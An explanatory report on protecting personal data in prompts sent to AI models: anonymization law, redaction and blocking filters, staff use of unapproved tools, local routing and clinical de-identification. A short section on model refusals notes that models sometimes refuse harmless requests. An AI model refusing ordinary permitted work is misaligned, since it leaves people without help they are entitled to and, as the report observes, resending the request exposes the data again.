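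### What the law counts as anonymous

Hospitals in the United States can meet the law's standard in two ways. One is Safe Harbor, which requires the hospital to remove 18 types of identifier and not to know that the remaining information could identify the patient. If Helen Marsh were an American patient, her note could still describe a woman born in 1971 who works for a ferry company and has multiple sclerosis. In a state with one ferry company, she might be the only person who fits that description.

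The alternative is expert determination. Someone with training in statistics has to find that the risk of a likely recipient identifying the patient is very small, and record the method and the result. The law sets no numerical threshold for "very small". An expert may let a hospital keep exact dates that Safe Harbor forbids, or may require it to remove a rare occupation that Safe Harbor allows. Expert determination is closer to what RAT-Bench measures, but it takes more work than running a scrubbing program.

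Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time and the available technology. Pseudonymized data can identify a person only when combined with additional information kept elsewhere, such as a mapping table. Whoever holds the table is still processing personal data. Whether the data is also personal for a recipient without the table was less clear until the EU Court of Justice ruled in EDPS v SRB on September 4, 2025.

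The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked the shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank for comments. It passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte under code numbers that only the SRB could link to names. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, objected that the SRB had not told people about Deloitte. Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026) explain in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* that, under the ruling in this case, the same pseudonymized data can be personal in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's. However, according to Mondaq's *French Supreme Court rules on pseudonymisation vs anonymisation*, the duty to inform people depends on the position of the organisation that collects the data, which must name the recipients even if the data will be anonymous to them.

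For the clinic, a prompt with placeholders is still personal data, and the clinic may have to tell patients about the AI provider. The same prompt may be anonymous to the provider, but only if the provider has no reasonable means of identifying the patient. The mapping table stays at the clinic, so whether the provider can identify the patient depends mostly on the quasi-identifiers left in the text. On July 7, 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted draft guidelines that take this relative approach. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the guidelines will replace a 2014 opinion once they are final.

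French decisions from 2026 show how strictly a regulator can apply the test. On May 26, the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined the health data company IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million. The company ran two databases with information from about 14,000 pharmacies and several thousand doctors. It cited the SRB ruling to argue that the data was anonymous and that the law did not apply. According to its *Health data* (2026), CNIL rejected this argument because every patient had a unique identifier, the data was very detailed, and someone could combine it with public information. CNIL fined the company for failing to inform patients properly, for weak security, and for other breaches of the conditions under which it had allowed the databases.

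In February, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (2026), upheld fines of €800,000, €200,000 and €800,000 against three companies of the Cegedim group in a similar case. It held that pseudonymized data counts as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant, for example because identifying someone would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The companies' data did not meet this standard. law.co.il's *France's High Court Clarifies the Boundary Between Pseudonymization and Anonymization* (2026) reports that CNIL had traced individual patients with an ordinary spreadsheet and the companies' own list of codes.

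These databases followed patients for years, and a single prompt reveals much less. But a filter that gives the same person the same surrogate in every conversation, as Jathanna's program does for indexed documents, can build up a similar record on the provider's side. Ten prompts about "Martin Cole" may each be harmless but together contain details that fit only one real person. Unless the task needs continuity between conversations, the filter should choose new surrogates for each one.

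### The objection that altered text only feels safe

Ganesh and colleagues call deleting, masking or generalizing parts of a prompt "a misplaced sense of safety". They argue that such filters work on the surface of the text, while an attacker can use everything that remains. They also warn that people who trust a filter may share more than they would without one, so an imperfect filter isn't necessarily better than none. More than half of the 31 papers on prompt privacy that they reviewed didn't discuss any limitations. All 11 tools they examined were meant for general use rather than a particular kind of work.

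The results from RAT-Bench support the first argument, at least for unusual people. For the second, Ganesh and colleagues don't measure how much more people share. They describe three users with different worries and think a filter may be good enough for one of them, Tao, who wants help with casual emails and would rather not reveal identifying details unnecessarily. They consider filters unsuitable for the other two: Avery, who is training for a marathon and fears targeted advertising, and Sasha, who works with confidential company documents.

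Their examples suggest the best reply, that the risk depends on who reads the text and what other information that person has. Avery's case is the clearest, because the provider can still identify Avery from the account after the name is removed from the prompt. The nurse is in a better position, because the account belongs to the clinic and the prompt is about someone else.

One version of the nurse's request hides the names but keeps the diagnosis. A reviewer at the provider who saw only this request would be looking for one person among tens of thousands in Britain. If the log also showed that the account belonged to an occupational health clinic in Whitby, the reviewer could narrow the search to the staff of a few local employers. A manager at Calder Ferries who saw the same log would probably recognize the employee at once, while the reviewer would have to look things up. The mapping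 table makes no difference in any of these cases.

Methods with mathematical guarantees don't yet solve the problem for ordinary text. One of them, differential privacy, makes random changes so that a reader can't be confident which of several similar prompts the user wrote. Ganesh and colleagues point out that if it replaces the name of a drug with that of a similar drug, the reader can still guess the illness. RAT-Bench tested one such tool, TEM, which randomly replaces words with related ones. TEM did worst of the twelve tools, leaving 88% of people re-identifiable on average across the plain and unusual texts. A setting with more noise would hide more but damage the text further.

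An organisation can test its own filter by choosing the likely readers and giving a strong model the information each would have. For a provider's reviewer, that is the altered prompt, the account name and web search. For a colleague, it is a staff list and what coworkers know about each other. The model should guess the details of a sample of people whose identities the testers know, and the testers should count how many other people fit its guesses. Any test that sends text outside the organisation should use invented cases or people who have consented, since a web search for a real patient's details would itself disclose them. Krčo and colleagues report that the ICO, in its guidance, now expects organisations to consider language models when they run the motivated intruder test. Testers should also repeat the test when stronger models appear, because a log that leaks this year may still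 be circulating next year.

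## Blocking, refusing or warning, and what users do next

If testing shows that altered text still identifies people, an organisation may block some prompts, or warn users and let them decide whether to send them. Either way, the nurse still has to write the letter, and Helen Marsh's privacy depends on what the nurse does next.

### How a block works

To set up a block, an administrator chooses which kinds of data the filter looks for, how confident the detector must be, and what happens when it finds something. When the filter blocks a prompt, the user sees a message and may be able to appeal.

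Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers such a filter to companies that use AI models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* lists 31 built-in data types, such as names and bank card numbers, and customers can add their own patterns, such as one for booking numbers. For each type, the administrator can block the text, mask the value, or only record that the filter found it. Masking replaces the value with an unnumbered type label such as {NAME}. Since April 2025, customers have been able to block or mask data in prompts as well as answers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025).

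AWS suggests blocking for a service that answers general questions from public documents, and masking for summaries of conversations between customers and support staff. Few questions about public documents need personal data, so blocking would stop few legitimate questions. But customer conversations nearly always contain names, so blocking them would leave almost nothing to summarize.

Going by AWS's list, masking would turn the nurse's prompt into "Draft a letter asking Calder Ferries to shorten the shifts of {NAME}, born 14 March 1971, of Whitby, who has multiple sclerosis." The list has no type for employers, dates of birth or illnesses, and the filter doesn't treat a town alone as an address. The date of birth and the town are probably enough to identify Helen Marsh. The main advantage of blocking over redaction is that finding the name is enough to stop the whole prompt, including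 details that the detector doesn't recognise.

Bedrock shows a fixed message that the administrator writes, so the nurse learns that the filter stopped the prompt but not which word triggered it. Bedrock also returns the matched value to the clinic's software, which could use it to show a more specific notice. Palo Alto Networks' *End User Coaching* describes a notice that lets users request an exemption, if the administrator allows it. When someone repeats the same blocked upload within 30 seconds, Palo Alto Networks' software shows only one notice.

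Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, built a filter that replaces sensitive values with placeholders. It has an unusual strict mode, which stops the whole request if the detector has less than 50% confidence in something it found. This is meant to keep doubtful values from getting through. But the filter could instead replace a doubtful value with a placeholder, which does little harm if the value turns out not to be sensitive. Stopping the request is worthwhile only when a single leak would be very serious.

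Blocking a prompt doesn't necessarily keep it out of the organisation's own logs. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, tells customers who want to keep prompts out of their logs to choose blocking over masking. But according to AWS, if a customer has turned on logging of model requests, the log keeps the original prompt even when the filter blocks or masks it. The clinic would have to mask the log separately. The filter also doesn't check personal data that the model passes to tools.

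### When the model refuses

When a model refuses a prompt, the provider already has the data in it. A clinic using the model can't adjust the rule behind the refusal or grant an exemption. If a nurse rewords the request and tries again, the patient's diagnosis goes to the provider a second time.

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests. For example, in RAT-Bench, GPT-5 often refused to guess personal details from synthetic conversations. That request resembles an attack, so the refusals aren't evidence that a model would refuse to write the nurse's letter. Before relying on a model for work with personal data, an organisation should test it on a sample of typical requests with invented names, count the refusals, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model.

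### What staff do without approval

Sapio Research surveyed 2,000 employees of large UK and US companies in November 2025 for BlackFog, which sells software to stop data leaks. 49% said they used AI tools at work that their employer hadn't approved. In the same survey, 34% used free versions of tools that their company had approved, according to BlackFog (2026). Consumer accounts often have much weaker terms, though an employee may think of the free version as the approved tool.

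TechRadar's *Is shadow AI a threat to your business?* reports that 33% of workers admitted sharing research or datasets with unapproved tools, 27% employee data such as names or pay, and 23% financial or sales data. It also cites a Cybernews survey in which 59% of workers used unapproved AI and 75% of those users had shared sensitive information with it. In a survey covered by Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, 15% of doctors admitted using an unapproved AI tool. ITPro's *UK firms left in the dark over what workers are sharing* reports that 35% of respondents to a survey by the security vendor SailPoint had shared data through external tools.

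These figures measure how many people already have access to an unprotected tool, not how many turned to one because a filter had stopped them. Some of those people would have used it even without a filter.

Network records don't depend on people remembering or admitting what they do. Netskope, which sells filters that inspect company traffic, reported in 2026 that the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% over the previous year, while the share with employer-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. The share using both rose from 4% to 9%.

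Netskope calls this shift encouraging, but the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same period. On these averages, an organisation that had 100 AI users, 78 of them with personal accounts, would now have 300, 141 of them with personal accounts. The number of people sending work through personal accounts would have grown by about 80%, even though their share fell.

The average organisation in the same report had 223 violations of its data rules a month across about 18,000 prompts, or roughly one for every 80 prompts. Source code accounted for 42% of violations, regulated data such as health records for 32%, and intellectual property for 16%. A filter that detects only personal data would miss many of them. Netskope thinks the true number is higher, because half of organisations have no enforceable data rules for AI apps and so record no violations.

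*Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Zscaler counted over 410 million violations involving ChatGPT in 2025, up 99% in a year. The total amount of data that employees sent to AI tools grew about as fast, by 93%, so the figures don't suggest that staff became less careful. Each violation is an alarm from a filter, so the totals may include false alarms and prompts that the filter stopped.

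### After a ban, or after an approved tool arrives

The best documented ban is on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot released in January 2025. Netskope's *Cloud and Threat Report* (2025) found that at the peak, people in 91% of organisations tried to use it. In 75% of organisations, a rule that blocked every unapproved AI app stopped them. On the busiest day, the average organisation blocked 0.16% of its users from using DeepSeek and allowed 0.002% to use it. Attempts then declined, which Netskope attributes to fading interest and to users changing their behaviour in response to the blocks.

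The records don't show what that change in behaviour was. Some people probably went back to ChatGPT, and others may have opened DeepSeek at home. The same report warns that blocks can push people to personal devices and mobile networks, which a company filter doesn't cover. DeepSeek was also easy to ban because few people wanted it and there were plenty of alternatives, so blocking the only chatbot a team relies on would be a harder test.

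Netskope also credits blocking with limiting the average organisation's increase in AI apps to two in a year, from six to eight, while the number of apps Netskope tracks rose from 317 to over 1,600. The comparison is weak evidence, since people don't need five times as many chatbots when five times as many are available.

Approved tools seem to draw people away from personal ones. *Regulated data dominates AI breaches in finance sector* (Williams, 2026) reports, from Netskope's data on finance, that use of AI apps managed by the employer rose from 33% to 79% while reliance on personal apps declined. However, 15% of users still switched between personal and corporate accounts, which Netskope attributes to approved tools lacking convenience or features that users want. There was no comparison group of similar firms without an approved tool, so part of the decline may have other causes, such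 as blocks on personal accounts. A security vendor executive quoted by SecurityBrief also argues for giving staff good tools, with warnings or blocks on sensitive uploads, because staff can get around an outright ban in several ways.

### Exposure through approved tools

A November 2026 survey weakens the idea that most leaks come from people avoiding the rules. BlackFog commissioned it from 400 people who make IT security decisions at companies with more than 500 employees, half in the UK and half in the US. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 47% said sensitive data had been exposed through an AI tool. Of those, 77% said a company-approved tool was involved.

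That is about 188 respondents with an incident and about 145 with one that involved an approved tool. The other 43 or so had no incident involving an approved tool, so workarounds alone can explain the incidents at only about a quarter of the affected companies. Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure*, describes the 77% as a share of incidents, but Mitchell gives it as a share of organisations. A company with one leak through its approved tool and twenty through personal accounts would count towards the 77%.

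Approved tools may also look worse than they are because companies can see what happens in them. Only 48% of respondents could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, so many leaks through personal accounts probably went unnoticed. Respondents may also have counted the free version of an approved product as approved. BlackFog sells protection for approved tools, so the result suits its business.

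Still, 77% is too high to dismiss, and the likely cause is a lack of technical enforcement. Among the respondents, 98% had a policy on AI use, but 35% had written rules about what not to put in prompts and no technical means of enforcing them. Coker adds that 54% could block unapproved tools, while 32% could detect them but not consistently stop them. Blocking other chatbots without filtering prompts to the organisation's own only moves the exposure to a provider it has a contract with.

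### What people do when warned

A warning leaves the choice to users, so it works only if they read it and act on it. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use a copy of ChatGPT's interface to summarize emails, search contracts and draft messages in two sessions. The researchers had put names, addresses and US social security numbers into the documents, and the students didn't know the study was about privacy.

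In the first session, which had no warnings, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy and sent most of the sensitive data. Another left out some details at first but stopped doing so in later tasks, and the last hardly used the chatbot.

In the second session, a panel opened whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of personal data. It listed each value and offered to replace it with a label, a broader term or a fake value, or to send the message unchanged. Three students altered everything the panel flagged and five altered some of it. Two sent everything unchanged, though one of them hardly used the chatbot and had less to send. The panel clearly changed behaviour, but seven of the ten students still sent some data after being warned about it.

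Eight students considered whether the chatbot needed the detail for the task, which was the most common reason and a sensible one. One kept the names in a set of emails because an accurate summary needed them. Other reasons are more worrying for a workplace. One student was more careful with their own contact details than with other people's, which they called "not good". This matters for clinicians and lawyers, who mostly handle other people's data. Another student stopped altering data after opting out of model training, though an opt-out doesn't stop a provider from storing the text. The same student later asked the chatbot to replace the names "to protect identity", but it had already received them.

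The researchers had also designed the panel to ignore health and financial details. Only one student looked for sensitive data that it hadn't flagged. Four others noticed such details, including a bank account number, or knew there might be some, but did nothing. This supports Ganesh and colleagues' concern that a filter can make people feel safer than they are, although the students didn't share more with the panel than without it.

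All ten students had the panel in their second session, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The data was invented, and the panel found every value of the types it covered without false alarms, which no real detector does. The reasons people gave are more useful than the study's percentages.

In a companion paper, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) examined whether the students learned anything. They surveyed the students at least a week before the first session and at least a week after the last. Three students mentioned masking individual details as a way to protect sensitive data in the first survey, and all ten did in the second. Of those ten, nine described replacing a value with a label, seven using a fake value, and two using a broader term.

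Beforehand, all ten students said they could leave sensitive information out, but afterwards only four mentioned this option. Leaving out a whole paragraph is often the safest choice when the task doesn't need it, so a panel that offers only replacements may steer people away from a better option. The surveys measured what the students could recall, and there was no later session to show whether they behaved differently.

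Hadi Nezhad and colleagues describe earlier tools that divide the work between program and user in other ways. Rescriber marks personal information and offers to delete it or make it more general. People who tried it tended to delete details that the task didn't need and generalize those that gave useful context. CLEAR summarizes the relevant privacy policies and uses a language model to describe what could go wrong. Casper automatically replaces identifiers with placeholders and warns users only about sensitive topics. Casper's approach seems the most practical for a busy clinic because it leaves users only the decisions that a program can't make.

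The available figure for behaviour at work comes from Netskope, which sells warnings and calls them coaching. In July 2024, Netskope reported that 57% of users changed what they were doing after an alert. The alerts include reminders that an app isn't approved as well as warnings about data in a prompt. Users who changed course may have edited the prompt, given up, or switched to a phone.

The company's numbers are also hard to compare between reports. In July 2024 it said that 65% of enterprises used coaching, but in its 2025 report it put the figure at 35% and described the practice as growing.

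The detector in the earlier example raises 190 correct alarms and 98 false ones a day. If 43% of users send the prompt anyway, about 82 sensitive prompts a day go out after a warning, along with the 10 the detector missed. If only 20 prompts a day were sensitive instead of 200, about five warnings in six would be false. People who have dismissed five false warnings are likely to dismiss the sixth without reading it, an effect security researchers call habituation.

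The student study can't show habituation, because it had a single session with warnings and no false alarms. The Netskope figure combines new users with people who may have seen hundreds of alerts. An organisation can measure habituation in its own records by comparing how often people send the prompt anyway after their first few warnings and after their fiftieth. If they do so more often later, the organisation should raise the threshold for warnings or replace values automatically instead of asking.

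### When a block exposes more than redaction

Suppose staff want help with 1,000 documents that contain sensitive data. If a tool blocks all of them, users then paste a share w of the documents into an unprotected tool. If the tool redacts and sends them instead, a share L still contains a sensitive value. Blocking therefore exposes 1,000 × w documents and redaction exposes 1,000 × L, so blocking exposes more documents whenever w is greater than L.

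If 1,000 users each submit one sensitive document, redaction exposes two of the documents at the 0.2% leak rate that Beskorovainyi measured for pii-roundtrip. Blocking exposes more if three or more users then take their documents to an unprotected tool. At the 58% leak rate measured for the best existing tool, GLiNER Guard, redaction exposes 580 documents, so blocking is better unless more than 580 users switch to an unprotected tool.

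This calculation counts a document with one missed address the same as a whole document pasted into a consumer chatbot. GLiNER Guard missed about two of the 26 values in each document. If the organisation counts exposed values instead of documents, redaction exposes about 8% of them, and blocking becomes worse than redaction once 8% of users, rather than 58%, paste the document into a consumer chatbot.

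The length of the text matters too, because a longer text can contain more sensitive values. Redaction is complete only if the detector finds every value, but a block works if the detector finds just one. If the detector finds each value with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, redaction misses at least one value in 1 − 0.95ⁿ of prompts with n values, while the block misses 0.05ⁿ of those prompts. The last two columns show the share of blocked users who would have to go elsewhere for the block to expose as much as redaction.

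| Values in the prompt | Prompts with a leak after redaction | Break-even, counting prompts | Break-even, counting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| 25 | 72% | 72% | 5% |

When a prompt contains only one sensitive value, blocking can't protect it better than redaction does. The filter catches the same prompts either way, and if it blocks them, users will send some of them unredacted to another tool. Blocking makes more sense for long documents, where redaction will almost certainly miss something, but its advantage shrinks if one missed value does much less harm than the full text.

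The sum leaves out several things that could change the result:

- **Identifying details.** A leak here means that a listed value got through. The nurse's prompt without the name would count as safe, although the date of birth and the town remain. Counting people who are still identifiable would favour blocking.
- **Users who abandon redaction.** If redaction spoils the answers, people will leave that tool too. If 5% do, redaction with a leak rate of 0.2% exposes about 5.2% of documents, and most of its advantage disappears.
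- **Where the data goes.** A value left in a business account's log does less harm than the same value in a consumer chat.
- **Work that doesn't get done.** Some blocked users do the task by hand or drop it, and false alarms stop harmless prompts.

None of the surveys above measures w. An organisation could estimate part of it by checking whether, in the minutes after a block, the user edits the prompt, asks for an exemption, or visits a consumer AI site on the company network. This would miss anything done on a personal phone, so the estimate would be a minimum.

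### Sending the request somewhere safer

An organisation can also let the user have an answer but change who receives the prompt, either by running a model on its own machines or by sending the request to a provider whose contract limits what it may keep and use.

Agyemang and colleagues tested the first option on 1,300 synthetic prompts containing 4,014 labelled values. A small local model sorted the requests, answered the simple ones and sent the complex ones to the cloud. They compared this with using placeholders, which they call redaction, and with having the local model rewrite the prompt to remove identifying details. The table shows the share of labelled values that left the machine in full or in part.

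| Method | Personal data | Passwords and keys | Indirect descriptions of people | Company code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders only | 15.3% | 31.8% | 95.0% | 58.5% |
| Simple requests stay local, the rest go out unchanged | 6.3% | 24.2% | 46.8% | 59.9% |
| Simple requests stay local, the rest get placeholders | 1.2% | 6.3% | 44.5% | 38.1% |
| The same, with rewriting as well | 0.6% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% |

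The third method's low leak rate for personal data depends on how many requests the local model kept. It kept 94% of the prompts with personal data, which the researchers had generated from 18 simple templates, but only 38% of the prompts with code. If a clinic's requests were as hard as the coding ones, the method would leak roughly 9.5% of personal values (0.62 × 15.3%) instead of 1.2%. The study doesn't report whether the local model's answers were good.

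The router sorted requests by difficulty, so a difficult request containing sensitive data still went to the cloud. An organisation that wants to use routing instead of blocking would have to route by sensitivity. Its local model would then also handle difficult sensitive requests, and some of its answers would be worse than those from a leading cloud model.

Every method that sent text out failed on indirect descriptions, such as "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor". Of 20 such prompts, a small judge model rated 19 as still identifying the person after the filter had added placeholders, and all 20 after rewriting. The local model kept 54% of these prompts on the machine, which provided nearly all the protection. For the rest, Agyemang and colleagues recommend a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a cloud computer whose contents the operator shouldn't be able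 to read. Before sending the prompt, the user's software checks a signed proof of the code running inside. They wrote a program for this check but didn't test a complete service.

Running a model locally requires hardware and staff time, and it adds delay. In one set of tests, sorting requests took a median of 1.7 to 2.6 seconds, while replacing values with placeholders took under 30 milliseconds. The organisation also becomes responsible for securing the model and everything connected to it. Netskope found that the share of organisations running AI on their own systems rose from under 1% to 54% in a year, but fewer than 0.1% of users worked with it, and other employees' use of cloud apps kept growing.

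With a contract, the organisation still gets the quality of a leading model, and the nurse can send the full prompt without stand-ins. A contract also suits secrets like the lawyer's £41 million. But the provider still receives everything, and a court can demand whatever the provider stores. The organisation has to negotiate the terms and check that they cover the model and features it uses. It must also keep checking, because terms change, as Anthropic's did for many customers with zero retention.

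## Healthcare

Hospitals use language models in direct care, such as summarizing a patient's chart before an appointment, and in research, such as finding everyone who reacted badly to a drug. Direct care usually requires the patient's real details, so the hospital protects them with a contract. Researchers rarely need to know who the patients are, so the hospital normally removes the identifiers first.

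### Direct care under a contract

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lets a hospital share patient records with a company that works on its behalf if the company signs a business associate agreement. The agreement sets out what the company may do with the records and requires it to protect them, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same terms. The hospital does not need each patient's permission to use records for treatment. In practice, the hospital's managers choose the company and the product, and clinicians decide which notes to enter. Hospitals in Britain and the EU need a similar contract with any company that processes patient data for them.

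AdventHealth, a Florida-based system of more than 50 hospitals, moved from ChatGPT Enterprise to ChatGPT for Healthcare, which adds compliance support and data protections for the industry. Physicians who review cases can use it to summarize charts, find relevant clinical information and draft an initial rationale, according to *AdventHealth deploys ChatGPT for Healthcare* in Becker's Hospital Review. Stanford has tested a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the model reads the message and some of the patient's chart, and that the clinician can edit the draft before sending it.

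Redaction would spoil both tasks, because a summary without the drugs, doses and dates is no use to a doctor. A hospital with a contract can still use placeholders for the name, address and record number, so that a leaked log reveals less. The detector may also replace clinical words, which happens more often than a reader would expect from most recall figures.

A business associate agreement covers only the products it names, so it does not protect what a doctor types into a personal account. A tool that keeps data private is also not necessarily suitable for treating patients. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute runs a GPT tool inside its own private network and describes it as HIPAA-compliant, but allows its use only for operations, administration and research. The institute warns users that the tool's answers may be incomplete, biased or false.

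### Research on de-identified notes

In the United States, notes that meet the Safe Harbor rule, or that an expert has judged safe, are no longer protected health information under HIPAA. A hospital can give them to researchers or send them to a model without a business associate agreement. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) note in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* that some US institutions instead get a waiver to do research on fully identified records, which they keep in a secure data warehouse.

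British law is stricter about the text but gives hospitals a standard way to share it. Notes without names are still personal data, so the hospital remains responsible for them. It usually keeps them in a secure data environment, a computer system that it or another approved body controls. Ford and colleagues compare this to a reference library, where people can read the books but can't take them home. Researchers need approval for their project, training in handling data, and an access agreement that they and their employer sign. They see only the data the project needs and can't bring in other datasets without permission. Staff check the results before they leave the system.

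One of the oldest of these systems belongs to the South London and Maudsley NHS trust, which provides mental healthcare to an area with about 1.3 million residents. A patient-led committee reviews every research application and reports to the trust's Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for keeping patient information confidential. Researchers who want to develop software on the raw text must also explain why they need it, how much they need, which programs they will use and how long they will keep it. A language model must run inside the environment unless the environment's operators approve a connection to it. If a researcher pastes a note into an outside chatbot, only de-identification still protects the patient.

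Few people have publicly re-identified patients from health data. Ford and colleagues cite a 2011 review that found only six published attacks, mostly by researchers who wanted to prove that it was possible, and none used clinical text. Only one of the six datasets met an existing standard for de-identification, and the attack on it identified about one person in 7,700. They also cite a US study that found no case of a patient being harmed or re-identified as a result of the hacks and leaks that exposed more than 90 million health records from 2019 to 2021. They know of no such case from sharing health data in the UK either.

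This record is less reassuring than it looks. The review of attacks is older than language models, and the New York University study has since tested an attack on scrubbed notes, with modest success. Most of the 90 million records came from hospitals' own servers or from emails, not from de-identified research databases, so many probably still had names on them. Someone who identifies a patient from a leak also has little reason to announce it.

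Ford and colleagues estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the probabilities that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it among the surrogates around it, and that the attacker gets into the environment. They put the first at 1% to 3%, based on the best tools' recall, and the other two close to zero. But the first figure is for a single identifier, and a long note has many. The calculation also leaves out quasi-identifiers, such as their own example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift.

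The paper's argument therefore depends mainly on restricting access, which protects patients whose notes still contain such details but doesn't apply to a prompt that leaves the environment. One of the researchers works for Akrivia Health, which runs this kind of platform for 20 NHS mental health trusts, and the paper presents that platform as an example of good practice.

### Clinical details removed by mistake

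De-identification software can also delete medical information. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, asked physicians how much this matters. The team used 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists in Alberta and 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. The real identifiers had already been removed from both sets, so the team filled the gaps with invented ones.

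Three tools then processed each set of documents. For each tool, the team randomly sampled 500 false alarms, words the tool had removed although they were not labeled as identifying a patient. A computer scientist and a physician decided which removals had changed the clinical content. Physicians rated a change as serious if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts by multiplying the serious share of the sample by the tool's total number of false alarms, then dividing by the number of documents.

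| Documents and tool | Clinical content changed, out of 500 | Serious, out of 500 | Serious removals per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta letters, Llama 3.3 | 89 | 67 | 1.6 |
| Alberta letters, Deidentify (adapted) | 22 | 15 | 2.7 |
| Alberta letters, ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 | 2.9 |
| Boston summaries, Llama 3.3 | 252 | 195 | 9.8 |
| Boston summaries, Deidentify | 444 | 387 | 12.1 |
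| Boston summaries, ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 | 3.6 |

Llama 3.3, the only general-purpose language model of the three, probably removed the fewest important words per Alberta letter, although it looks worst in the samples. It raised only 2,404 false alarms on those letters, compared with 18,485 for Deidentify and 29,609 for the combination of ClinicalBERT and Presidio. Most of the other tools' false alarms were the names and details of doctors and clinics, which the team had decided to keep. With only 10 or 15 serious cases, the samples are too small to rank the tools with confidence. ClinicalBERT had an advantage on the Boston summaries because its training included notes from the same database.

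Aghakasiri and colleagues write that 70% to 80% of false alarms caused changes that doctors considered serious, but that is roughly the share among only the removals that changed clinical content. Among all false alarms in the samples, the share ranges from 2% to 77%.

In one of the study's examples, removing "stop" from "stop smoking" reverses the advice. Other examples are drug names, doses and the patient's age. Diseases named after people carry a similar risk, since a recogniser that takes "Addison" for a surname will turn "Addison's disease" into "[PERSON]'s disease". Some medical details are removed deliberately. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (Miranda, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses intensive care notes in which rare diseases and their treatments count as identifiers. Removing them protects the patient but makes the notes useless for studying those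 diseases.

Of Llama's 500 apparent false alarms on the Alberta letters, 23 were patient identifiers that the human reviewers had missed.

Aghakasiri and colleagues also tried to automate the physicians' review. Their program splits the original and altered notes into short passages, and a language model judges whether each altered passage has lost clinical information. In Alberta letters altered by Llama, it found 15 of 21 clinical changes and raised no false alarms. In Boston summaries, it found 8 of 10 but wrongly flagged 64 passages. An older method, which compares the diagnosis codes that a model predicts before and after de-identification, agreed poorly with the human judgments because many important details don't affect the code. A clinician still has to read a sample of the altered notes.

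The study probably underestimates the damage because it treats most dates as irrelevant. In one example from the program's instructions, a patient tested positive in May 2001 and had a fever in April 2013. Replacing both dates with [DATE] counts as no clinical change, even though a reader can no longer tell that the two events were almost 12 years apart.

### Shifting dates and capping ages

Dates are the most common identifier in many clinical notes. *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (Landes, Chaise and colleagues, 2025) reports 11.2 million masked items in the MIMIC-III notes, including 4.4 million dates. Hospitals often shift all of a patient's dates by the same random interval to keep the order of events. The table shows two such shifts for an invented patient aged 91.

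| Event | Real date | Shifted by 100 days | Shifted by 314 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribes amoxicillin | Mon 5 Jan 2026 | Wed 15 Apr 2026 | Mon 12 Jan 2032 |
| Rash appears, doctor stops the drug | Thu 8 Jan 2026 | Sat 18 Apr 2026 | Thu 15 Jan 2032 |
| Hospital admits patient with flu | Mon 12 Jan 2026 | Wed 22 Apr 2026 | Mon 19 Jan 2032 |
| Patient goes home | Wed 21 Jan 2026 | Fri 1 May 2026 | Wed 28 Jan 2032 |

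After either date shift, a reader can still see that the rash appeared three days after the prescription and that the patient spent nine days in hospital. If the notes go to a language model, the program can store the size of the shift locally and subtract it from any dates in the answer.

The 100-day shift moves a winter illness to late April, so a model asked to explain the patient's fever might treat flu as unlikely. Shifting dates by a whole number of weeks that is close to a whole number of years keeps both the season and the day of the week. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* describes a similar method, which moves each patient's stay to a date between 2100 and 2200. The season can also matter for research. *Open Access Dataset and Common Data Model for Pulse Oximeter Performance Data* preserves it because people's exposure to the sun changes over the year.

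A date shift that preserves the season can still hide an outbreak. Suppose the patient in the next bed caught flu on 11 January 2026, and the program moved that patient's dates by 470 weeks. The two cases would appear to be three years apart, so a reader would not suspect that one patient had infected the other. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* points out that shifting each patient's dates by a different amount also makes it harder to study how queues build up on a busy day.

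A hospital could instead shift every patient's dates by the same secret interval. *How does date-rounding affect phylodynamic inference for public health?* proposes this for the dates attached to virus samples. Outside researchers could then estimate how long an outbreak had been going on, and the health agency could use the interval to work out when it began. However, anyone who recognises one event and knows its true date can calculate the interval and recover every patient's dates.

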